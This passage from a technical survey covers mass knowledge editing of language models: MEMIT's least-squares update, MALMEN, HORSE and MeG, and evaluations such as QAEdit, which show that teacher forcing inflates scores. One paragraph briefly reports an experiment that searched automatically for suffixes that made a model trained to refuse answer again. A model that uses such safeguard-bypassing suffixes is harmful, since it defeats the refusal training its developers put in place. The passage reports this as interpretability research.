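An edit changes a layer's output for every key that overlaps with its own. Suppose keys have two entries, and consider one entry of the layer's output. The first edit should raise this output by 1 for the key $(1, 0)$, and the second should lower it by 1 for the key $(1, 1)$. The smallest weight changes that make each edit separately are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$. Their sum is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which raises the output for the first key by only 0.5 and doesn't change the output for the second key. But the weight change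 $(1, -2)$ makes both edits exactly.

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, call this the cancellation effect. They made 512 zsRE edits to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with the same kind of editor network. Adding up the network's outputs gave the new answer for 52.2% of the edit prompts, while combining them by least squares gave it for 99.7%.

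Cancellation doesn't explain all of MEND's failures, however. When Tan and colleagues retuned MEND for large batches but still added up its edits, success with 125 edits rose from 0.67 to 0.91. The loss of accuracy on other questions also rose, from 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points.

### MEMIT's least-squares update

MEMIT extends ROME's formula from one fact to many. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, again treat $W_{proj}$, here written $W$, as a memory of key-value pairs. Let the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ be the old keys and values, and let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the new ones, with one column per edited fact. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should fit both sets:

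$$\min_{\hat{W}}\; \|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and writing $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$ gives

$$(W + \Delta)\,(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = V_0K_0^T + VK^T.$$

As in the derivation of ROME, the original matrix satisfies $WK_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$ by assumption. Subtracting this leaves $\Delta\,(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = (V - WK)K^T$, so

$$\Delta = RK^T\,(C_0 + KK^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - WK, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^T.$$

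Each column of $R$ is the value the layer should return for one fact minus the value it returns now. $C_0$ corresponds to ROME's $C$, and Meng and colleagues again estimate it from sampled text. Its scale matters here, so they multiply the average of $kk^T$ by a constant $\lambda$, which is 15,000 for GPT-J. This treats the layer as if it held 15,000 typical old keys. A larger $\lambda$ protects the model's other behaviour better but makes more edits fail.

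ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows an error. For a single fact with key $k$ and gap $r$, MEMIT's formula becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^T}{1 + \rho}, \qquad \rho = k^TC_0^{-1}k.$$

ROME's update has $\rho$ in the denominator instead of $1 + \rho$, so MEMIT makes the same change as ROME multiplied by $\rho/(1+\rho)$. In the two-key example above, setting $C_0$ to 0.1 times the identity matrix gives changes of about 0.76 and −0.84 instead of 1 and −1. Meng and colleagues think MEMIT's softer condition is why ROME still does better on rewordings when there are only a few edits.

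### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT edits six feed-forward layers of GPT-J, numbered 3 to 8 counting from 0. For each fact separately, it first searches for a vector $\delta_i$ that makes the model produce the new answer when added to the hidden state after layer 8, at the last token of the subject. The search takes 25 steps of gradient descent and keeps $\delta_i$ shorter than three quarters of the length of the original hidden state.

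The editor then works upwards from layer 3. That layer receives a sixth of each $\delta_i$ as its gap $r_i$, and the formula above turns the gaps into a weight change. Changing layer 3 alters the inputs to the layers above it, so the editor runs the model again and measures how much of each $\delta_i$ is still missing. Layer 4 receives a fifth of the remainder, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 receives everything left, so each layer contributes about equally.

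Editing more layers improved success on the edit prompt, rewordings of it and neighbouring subjects. Editing late feed-forward layers or attention layers worked considerably worse.

### Ten thousand edits with MEMIT

The table shows the results when Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 CounterFact records into GPT-J. As before, the model passes a test if it assigns a higher probability to the right object than to the wrong one.

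| Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 29 minutes |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 98 seconds |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 12.3 hours |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 7.4 hours |

MEMIT is the only method here that made most of the edits without badly damaging the model. Fine-tuning scored fairly well on the edit prompt, but the resulting model wrote very repetitive text (a fluency score of 293.9, against 622.4 before editing and 619.9 with MEMIT). MEND hardly changed the model, which explains its good score on neighbours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MEND because its editor network had learned to make single edits. Its time of 98 seconds also excludes the time to train that network.

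MEMIT took about 6.5 hours, most of its running time, to search for the 10,000 vectors $\delta_i$ one at a time. These searches are independent, so they could run in parallel. ROME's edits must run in sequence, because each one starts from the model that the previous edit produced.

MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where 10,000 edits scored 97.2% on edit prompts, 82.2% on rewordings and 70.8% on neighbours. On 10,000 true zsRE facts, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of edit prompts and 89.7% of rewordings. In a small practical trial, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place 289 stars in their constellations. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 86%, still well below the CounterFact figure.

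### MALMEN: least squares for an editor network

MALMEN keeps MEND's editor network and changes how the edits are combined. For each token $j$, the network receives the key $u_j$ and the output gradient, and produces a separate weight change $S_j$. On its own, this change would shift the layer's output for that token by $d_j = S_ju_j$. MALMEN collects the keys into a matrix $U$ and the shifts into a matrix $D$, and looks for one weight change $S$ that produces nearly the same shifts:

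$$\min_S\; \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = DU^T\,(UU^T + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This has the same form as MEMIT's update, with $U$ in place of $K$ and $D$ in place of $R$. The main difference is the term that limits the edit. MEMIT uses $C_0$, which penalises changes most in the directions most common among ordinary keys, whereas MALMEN uses $\lambda I$, which penalises every direction equally. $\lambda I$ contains no information about other text, so MALMEN has to learn locality in training, as MEND does. It also learns $\lambda$ for each layer.

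MEMIT finds each shift by gradient descent, while MALMEN uses a trained network to produce the shifts from a gradient. The methods also differ in where they get their keys. MEMIT takes them from the end of the subject's name in early layers, and MALMEN takes them from the tokens that output the answer, in the last six blocks of GPT-J.

Training such an editor on thousands of facts would normally need too much memory, because backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of both networks for every token. Tan and colleagues separate the two networks:

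1. The editor network computes the weight change for the whole batch without storing its intermediate results.
2. The edited language model answers the rewordings and unrelated questions, a few at a time. The program adds up the gradient of the training loss with respect to each edited matrix. This gradient is the size of the matrix, however many facts there are.
3. A formula converts it into a gradient for each shift: $\nabla_D L = \nabla_{\hat{W}} L\,(UU^T + \lambda I)^{-1}U$.
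4. The editor network processes the facts again, a few at a time, and learns from these gradients.

The result is the same as with ordinary backpropagation. The largest batch was 16,384 zsRE facts, on both GPT-J and T5-XL. For 8,192 facts on GPT-J, Tan and colleagues report 99.7% success on edit prompts, 92.8% on rewordings and 25.1% accuracy on unrelated questions.

These scores count tokens, so a nearly correct answer earns partial credit even though a user would count it as wrong. Most of the errors that Tan and colleagues list for T5-XL are of this kind. One edited model named a record label "Rawurban Noize Records" instead of "Suburban Noize Records", and the answer to an unrelated question changed from "New York City" to "San York City".

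Tan and colleagues report that MALMEN took 12.25 hours, including training, to edit 16,384 facts in GPT-J, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours. But at the speed Meng and colleagues measured, MEMIT would need about 12 hours for that many facts. The hardware and code differed, so it isn't clear that MALMEN is faster.

### Several facts about one subject

Least squares can combine edits whose keys overlap, but it can't give one key two different values. MEMIT's keys, like ROME's, depend only on the subject, so edits to Messi's team and to his native language have the same key. Meng and colleagues remove contradictory requests from a batch, such as two different teams for Messi, but allow different relations for the same subject.

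Suppose a batch contains $n$ facts with the same key $k$, with gaps $r_1, \dots, r_n$ whose average is $\bar{r}$, and ignore all other edits. MEMIT's formula then gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{n\rho}{1 + n\rho}\,\bar{r}.$$

When several new facts share a subject, the layer's output moves towards the average of the values requested for them. With two facts, each gets at most half of the change it needs, even if the two changes would have been compatible. Higher layers can't repair this, because once the hidden state has reached the average, the remaining changes needed for the two facts are exact opposites and cancel. An editing method could avoid this by searching for a single value that gives the right answer to all the new facts about a subject.

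Meng and colleagues tested batches that mixed two relations, such as people's citizenship and their places of work. With up to 700 facts, the scores were close to the average for the two relations edited separately. But the two relations only had to apply to the same type of subject, such as people, so this didn't test editing several facts about the same person.

MALMEN should be less affected by this problem, because its keys come from the end of the prompt and can depend on the relation. It may have more trouble with facts that share a relation, since Liu and colleagues found that such facts have similar keys at the end of the prompt. An editor has little control over this similarity because, as *O-Edit* (2024) points out for sequential edits, the model determines the keys, so training can't make them less alike.

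### HORSE: removing overlap between layers

*Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on MALMEN with a method called HORSE. Like MALMEN, HORSE changes the second matrix in each feed-forward layer of the last six blocks, and it adds no new weights to the model. It replaces $D_l$, the requested shifts for layer $l$, with $D_l - c\,D_{l-1}$, choosing $c$ so that the result is orthogonal to $D_{l-1}$, the shifts for the layer below. This is meant to stop neighbouring layers from making the same change. HORSE also trains its editor network directly on these shifts.

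With 8,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2 7B, HORSE scored 90.3% on edit prompts, 86.3% on rewordings and 60.2% on locality, compared with 90.1%, 82.9% and 45.8% for MALMEN. Most of the locality gain remained without the subtraction that gives HORSE its name, with a score of 58.0%. On CounterFact, HORSE raised success on LLaMA-2's edit prompts from MALMEN's 46.0% to 83.5%, but on Mistral-7B the two methods were practically equal.

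Gu and colleagues also report that HORSE preserves general abilities, but their evidence is weak. The unedited LLaMA-2 scored 13.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would give about 25%, and several edited models scored higher than the original.

### MeG: a new neuron for each question

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) presents MeG, a method that adds one neuron to one feed-forward layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. The neuron's weights are different for each question, so MeG doesn't have to fit all the facts into one matrix.

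To prepare MeG, Wan and colleagues train a separate neuron for every fact until it makes the model give the new answer. They then train a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, to produce each fact's neuron from an encoding of the question. The encoding comes from a text encoder trained on pairs of rewordings, so questions with the same meaning get similar encodings.

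MeG uses a small classifier to determine whether to apply the neuron. The classifier learns to match each edited question to a category picked at random from ten. Its confidence becomes high on questions it was trained on and stays low on others. When its confidence is low, MeG sets the neuron's weights to zero and the original model answers.

The table shows results for 10,000 edits to GPT-J. The model had to generate the whole answer without teacher forcing, meaning that the test did not supply the correct earlier tokens. "Others kept" again means the share of unrelated questions whose answers did not change.

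| Method | zsRE: edit prompt | zsRE: rewordings | zsRE: others kept | CounterFact: edit prompt | CounterFact: rewordings | CounterFact: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.7% | 100.0% | 59.6% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT | 88.1% | 62.5% | 20.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% | 26.2% |
| MALMEN | 96.8% | 59.4% | 16.6% | 100.0% | 26.4% | 13.8% |
| MeG | 99.1% | 61.7% | 84.0% | 99.0% | 61.0% | 61.5% |

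MeG's advantage is almost entirely in locality. Much of this comes from the classifier, which switches the edit off. On Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, MeG kept 91.1% of other zsRE answers with the classifier and 48.9% without it, still more than MALMEN's 18.2%. Rewordings remain a weakness, and on GPT-J, success on reworded zsRE questions fell from 83.6% with 1,024 edits to 61.7% with 10,000.

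The low locality scores for MEMIT and MALMEN partly reflect a stricter test, because Wan and colleagues also count changes to answers that were already wrong. Baseline scores also vary between papers in ways that are harder to explain. MALMEN's success on CounterFact edit prompts with GPT-J is 100.0% in Wan and colleagues' tests but only 62.4% in those by Gu and colleagues, who made fewer edits. Small differences between scores from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

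MeG is arguably closer to an external memory than to an edit, since the new facts are in the diffusion model rather than in GPT-J. Generating a neuron added about 0.03 seconds per question for Phi-2.

### How editor networks improve with size

Most editing papers test one or two sizes of editor network. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, varied the size systematically, although they say their work is not about knowledge editing. Their network takes a short list of facts and generates LoRA adapters for a language model from the Qwen2.5 family, whose original weights stay frozen. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product adds to the output of one of the model's weight matrices.

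They fitted the final loss to a power law, $L = ax^b$, where $x$ is the quantity they varied. For the network's width, $b$ was −0.096, so doubling the width lowered the loss by about 6%. Depth had nearly the same effect (−0.088). The size of the language model mattered more, with an exponent of −0.226, or about 14% per doubling. On reworded questions from subject areas left out of training, doubling the network's width lowered the loss by only about 2.5%.

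On these reworded questions, increasing the size of the language model reduced the loss faster with generated adapters (−0.107) than with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning (−0.083) or full fine-tuning (−0.069). Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that the advantage of generated adapters grows with model size. This is a tentative extrapolation, because the fits use only four or five model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters.

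These results provide little evidence about editing thousands of facts in one batch. The network received at most 52 facts at a time, because its input was limited to 512 tokens, and each question depended on only one fact. The size of the network that generated the adapters is also a practical problem. In the largest experiments, it had about 2.5 billion parameters, while the language model it adapted had 1.5 billion.

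## Does an edited fact survive rewording and free-form answers?

Edited facts survive rewording and free-form answers much less often than published scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked edited models questions the way a user would. On average, the models answered 39% of the questions about edited facts correctly, compared with 96% under the usual test of the same edits.

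### Why a high generality score can mislead

A generality score depends on how much the rewordings differ from the edit prompt and on what counts as giving the new answer. The usual tests are lenient, because zsRE's back-translated questions stay close to the original and CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

Two papers report very different scores for ROME on reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues reported success on 96.4% of CounterFact rewordings with GPT-2 XL. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 46.7% for the same method, model and data set. Its measure is evidently stricter, since the unedited model scores 3.4% on it, compared with 24.7% in Meng and colleagues' test. Differences in implementation may also explain part of the gap.

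### How teacher forcing hides a wrong answer

Answers of several tokens create another problem. A language model normally writes one token, reads it back, and then writes the next. Under teacher forcing, the test replaces whatever the model wrote with the correct token before asking for the next one. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's own output, the prediction at position $j$ is

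$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1}) \quad \text{under teacher forcing},$$

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1}) \quad \text{under free decoding}.$$

Suppose we edit a model to answer "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", treating each name as one token. The edit is too weak, so the model's first choice is still "Albert".

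| Correct token | Teacher forcing: answer so far | Teacher forcing: prediction | Free decoding: answer so far | Free decoding: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm | – | Albert | – | Albert |
| Conrad | Wilhelm | Conrad | Albert | Einstein |
| Röntgen | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Albert Einstein | (full stop) |

The usual score is the share of tokens that match the target answer, measured with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets only the first token wrong, the edit scores two out of three, although a user would read "Albert Einstein". After "Wilhelm Conrad", even a model with a poor memory of the prize could probably guess "Röntgen".

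Teacher forcing inflates the scores here only because the test gives partial credit for each correct token. If a model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, it also generates the correct answer on its own, given the same prompt and assuming it always picks its most probable token, because each token it generates matches the one the test would have supplied.

### Testing edits like ordinary question answering

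Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from the existing collections Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 supplied the rewordings, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"

They edited three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, using only questions that each model had answered incorrectly. This left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. Every edit started from the original model. Besides MEND, ROME (in a corrected version) and MEMIT, they tested three other methods:

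- FT-M fine-tunes the model with a loss on the whole answer.
- GRACE leaves the weights alone and stores each edit in a codebook, which it consults when a hidden state is similar enough.
- WISE keeps edits in a side memory, and a router chooses between that memory and the original one.

They scored each edit in two ways. The two tests differ in four choices:

| Choice | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
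|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | A short instruction, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model reads its own tokens |
| Where the answer ends | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model produces a stop sign, such as a full stop or new line |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

The next table gives the QAEdit results for Llama-2-7b-chat and, in the last row, the average over all methods and models.

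| Method | Reliability, usual test | Reliability, question answering | Generality, usual test | Generality, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.966 | 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.900 | 0.328 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.744 | 0.411 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.791 | 0.450 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.383 | 0.087 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.877 | 0.122 |
| Average, all models | 0.956 | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.351 |

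All six methods scored nearly perfectly on the edit prompt in the usual test, but their scores differed clearly in question answering. GRACE and WISE, the newest of the six, were among the best on the usual test and the worst in question answering.

Average reliability also fell from 0.956 to 0.438 on zsRE and from 0.965 to 0.557 on CounterFact, so QAEdit's questions are not the main cause of the drop. The question-answering test sometimes gives higher scores. On CounterFact rewordings, ROME's score on Llama-3-8b rose from 0.422 to 0.491, and MEMIT's rose from 0.516 to 0.557.

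### Which test choices inflate scores most

To separate the effects of the four choices, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows their reliability scores, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. MEND is missing because it didn't work with this model's architecture.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
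|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 | 0.971 |
| Instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 | 0.805 |
| No teacher forcing | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 | 0.613 |
| Judge instead of a token count | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 | 0.545 |
| Model decides where to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.344 |

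Teacher forcing and cutting the answer to the correct length inflated scores most, by 19 and 20 percentage points on average. The instruction lowered the average by 17 points, mainly because GRACE failed to detect the edited question when the instruction came before it. The other four methods lost only 6 or 7 points.

The size of these effects depends on the input. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered the average by only 4 points, while letting the model decide where to stop lowered it from 0.906 to 0.298. An edited model often gives the right answer and then keeps generating text. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. In another, it answers a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" and adds that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

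The judge marks both of these answers wrong. That is reasonable for the one with the false addition, but the one that repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" five times still names the prize winner. The average of 0.389 is therefore better read as the rate of clean, correct answers than as the share of facts the edits installed. When the test cut answers to the right length but kept the other three changes, ROME still succeeded on 78% of questions.

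### A thousand edits in a row

Somebody who maintains a model would correct errors as they are found, so Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another to the same model. Average reliability in question answering fell to 9.3%. FT-M averaged 40.5% over the three models, while the other methods averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2%, and MEND scored zero even on the usual test.

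Grouping edits into batches didn't solve the problem. On Llama-3-8b, no batch size brought success above 30% for 1,000 edits. MEMIT worked best with all the edits in a single batch, while FT-M worked best with one edit at a time. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 questions in five batches of 20, each new batch destroyed some earlier edits and was itself less successful. A later section covers the causes of this decline.

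### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can also give the new answer to a prompt but return to the old one when other text comes before the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct is edited to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and it then completes "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model completes the same sentence with Joe Biden.

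They tried three kinds of preceding text: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often the old answer returned in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on prompts based on CounterFact. PMET and AlphaEdit are more recent direct-editing methods.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
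| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.7% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if the old answer had already returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so the rates in the table don't measure how common the problem is across all edits. The results still show that newer methods haven't solved it. AlphaEdit and PMET weren't used to choose the prompts, but they did worst with two of the three kinds of text, even though they scored at least 94.9% on the edit prompt alone.

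To explain the effect, Xie and colleagues compared runs with and without the preceding text and copied hidden states from one run into the other. They found two contributing causes. In early layers, the preceding text weakens the build-up of the new answer at the last token of the subject, though the new answer still ranks above the old one there. In late layers, some attention heads add the old answer to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, while feed-forward layers at that position make the old answer less probable.

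In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, switching off the attention heads that most strongly favoured the old answer reduced its probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so these heads are only part of the cause. Xie and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to split each head's output matrix into directions. Removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer lowered its probability by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 21.6 for switching off the heads, but raised the new answer's probability by 6.5 points, compared with 4.2.

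This explanation fits the earlier evidence that attention weights hold some factual associations, since ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward matrices. But the preceding text is always about the old answer and usually names it, so the heads may partly be copying a name from the prompt. A related experiment makes it less likely that copying explains the whole effect. Xie and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct to refuse questions about certain topics, then searched automatically for suffixes that made it answer again. In a test with only 50 prompts, removing the same kind of directions lowered the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54.0% to 29.0%.

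### Facts that depend on the text they came from

New information usually comes as running text rather than as triples. The obvious way to edit a model from a passage is to fine-tune it to predict each next token of that passage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* that a model edited this way recalls facts from late in the passage much less well than facts from the beginning.

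Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were edited with plain fine-tuning and with LoRA and AdaLoRA, two methods that train small added matrices. They were then tested on AKEW, a data set whose questions follow the order of the facts in each passage. Scores were lower for facts after the sixth than for the first facts, by up to 56.0% on ROUGE, which measures shared words, and up to 38.3% on BERT Score, which measures similarity of meaning.

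Zhou and colleagues attribute this to context reliance. In training, a fact that appears late in a passage always follows the earlier text, but a question about it usually comes without that text. For example, a model might learn that Messi won the 2022 World Cup from a passage that begins with his date of birth, and then fail to recall it when the question doesn't mention that date. To test this, they put the preceding text before the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely, which indicates that the edit had stored the fact in a form that depended on its original context.

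They also prove that gradient descent can cause this in a simplified transformer. A small example shows why. Let a relevant token have the vector $(1, 0)$ and a context token the vector $(0, 1)$. When both are present, the model reads their sum, rescaled to length 1, which is $u = (0.71, 0.71)$. Suppose the old answer's score is the first entry of whatever vector the model reads. The new answer's weights start at zero, and a gradient step adds $u$ to them. (The example ignores the step's effect on the old answer.)

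- With both tokens, the new answer scores $u \cdot u = 1$ and the old answer scores 0.71, so the model gives the new answer.
- Without the context token, the model reads $(1, 0)$. The new answer now scores 0.71 and the old answer scores 1, so the old answer returns.

The proof covers a single gradient step on a single example, so the recovery experiment is better evidence about real models.

Two simple remedies failed. Splitting each passage into separate sentences slightly improved recall of facts late in the passage but reduced recall of early ones, perhaps because a sentence that begins with "he" no longer shows whom it is about. Training on paraphrases of the passage lowered recall at every position.

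Zhou and colleagues' own remedy, COIN, trains the model to make the same prediction from the last $k$ tokens as from the whole preceding text:

$$L_{align} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t)\big).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the passage. COIN adds this term to the ordinary loss. It also adds a penalty on weight changes in directions common among ordinary keys, similar to ROME's use of $C$. ROUGE fell by 22.9% between early and late facts with COIN, compared with 41.8% with plain fine-tuning. On AKEW's sentence-completion questions, COIN raised the overall ROUGE score of Llama3-8B from 51.8% to 60.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining decline comes from using the same $k$ for every fact, although some facts need more context than others.

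UnKE and AnyEdit, two earlier methods for editing from text, scored 19.2% and 19.7% on the same questions, barely above the unedited model's 17.6%. Their developers had tested them mainly on reproducing the whole passage, which a model can evidently do without being able to answer questions about it.

Teacher forcing also affects training. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that earlier text in a passage can make a new fact look like a plausible continuation even to a model that doesn't know it. The loss on that fact is then misleadingly low, so training may do too little to teach it to the model.

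### An editor network with an information bottleneck

Chen and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to overfitting, either to the edit prompt or to the kind of facts an editor network was trained on. Like MEND, their editor IBKE works from the gradient, but it first compresses the gradient into a small vector. Training penalises the amount of information in this vector, so it should keep only what the edit needs to generalise. IBKE then uses the vector to adjust the gradient and to set the strength of the update at each token.

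The table shows results on Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues trained MEND and IBKE on UniEdit, a large set of facts from 25 subject areas. For the rows marked "extra data", they added a small number of other training examples.

| Method | UniEdit: generality | CounterFact: generality | CounterFact: locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 64.9% | 46.1% | 99.6% |
| MEND | 71.2% | 45.4% | 83.5% |
| IBKE | 96.2% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
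| MEND, extra data | 72.2% | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| IBKE, extra data | 96.2% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

IBKE does very well on facts of the kind it was trained on. Without the extra examples, its lead over MEND on CounterFact shrinks to about 10 points and its locality is worse. The bottleneck therefore seems to help with unfamiliar facts, but suitable training examples help much more. These benchmark scores are not comparable with Yang and colleagues' question-answering results, so they don't show whether IBKE's edits work in free-form answers.

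### Preference-optimised editing

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, do report scores under free decoding. Their method, GLIME, fine-tunes five feed-forward layers on one fact after another. Each step also trains the model to prefer the better of two responses to an unrelated question, such as one about treatments for premature grey hair. If $u$ is that question, $y^+$ the better response and $y^-$ the worse one, the added loss is

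$$L_{pref} = -\log \sigma\big(\log P(y^+ \mid u) - \log P(y^- \mid u)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The aim is to keep the model's general way of answering intact, so that it doesn't overfit to the edit prompt. GLIME also repeats a few earlier edits at each step and removes the part of each gradient that overlaps with earlier updates.

Jung and colleagues made 1,000 edits from MQuAKE, a data set designed for multi-step questions, and 743 from zsRE. They tested each model after its last edit.

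| Model and data | Method | Edit prompt, teacher forcing | Edit prompt, free decoding | Rewordings, teacher forcing | Rewordings, free decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 51.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, MQuAKE | GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 98.6% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 38.9% |
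| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MQuAKE | GLIME | 95.8% | 77.2% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, zsRE | AlphaEdit | 88.2% | 53.8% | 82.0% | 45.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, zsRE | GLIME | 91.5% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | AlphaEdit | 98.4% | 35.4% | 87.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | GLIME | 94.8% | 41.7% | 90.7% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit came closest to GLIME. None of the other five methods, including MEMIT and the corrected ROME, exceeded 28% under free decoding. GLIME's advantage was large on MQuAKE, but on zsRE with Qwen it still failed on most rewordings, despite scoring 90.7% under teacher forcing.

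Jung and colleagues' free-decoding test is also more lenient than Yang and colleagues'. It limits the model to 16 tokens and counts the answer as right if the correct text appears anywhere in them, so a model that repeats itself or adds something false can still pass. This leniency probably explains why some scores on rewordings are higher under free decoding than under teacher forcing.

GLIME's success on rewordings depends more on repeating earlier edits than on the preference loss. In LLaMA, free-decoding success on MQuAKE rewordings fell from 80.0% to 63.3% without the repeated edits and to 74.5% without the preference loss. When each was used alone, the preference loss raised success from 12.0% to 60.1%, and repeating earlier edits raised it to 61.5%.

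## Do edits reach the facts that follow from them?

Edits mostly don't reach the facts that follow from them if the model has to answer straight away. A model edited to name Rishi Sunak as British prime minister usually does so when asked, but it may still name Boris Johnson's wife when asked who is married to the prime minister. Results improve if the model writes out its reasoning first, or if an editor network has been trained on questions of this kind.

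### One edit, six tests

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set called RippleEdits. Some of its edits insert facts that had recently entered Wikidata, a public database. The others insert false facts about random or popular subjects. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the question used in each of the six tests of this edit.

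| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
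| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

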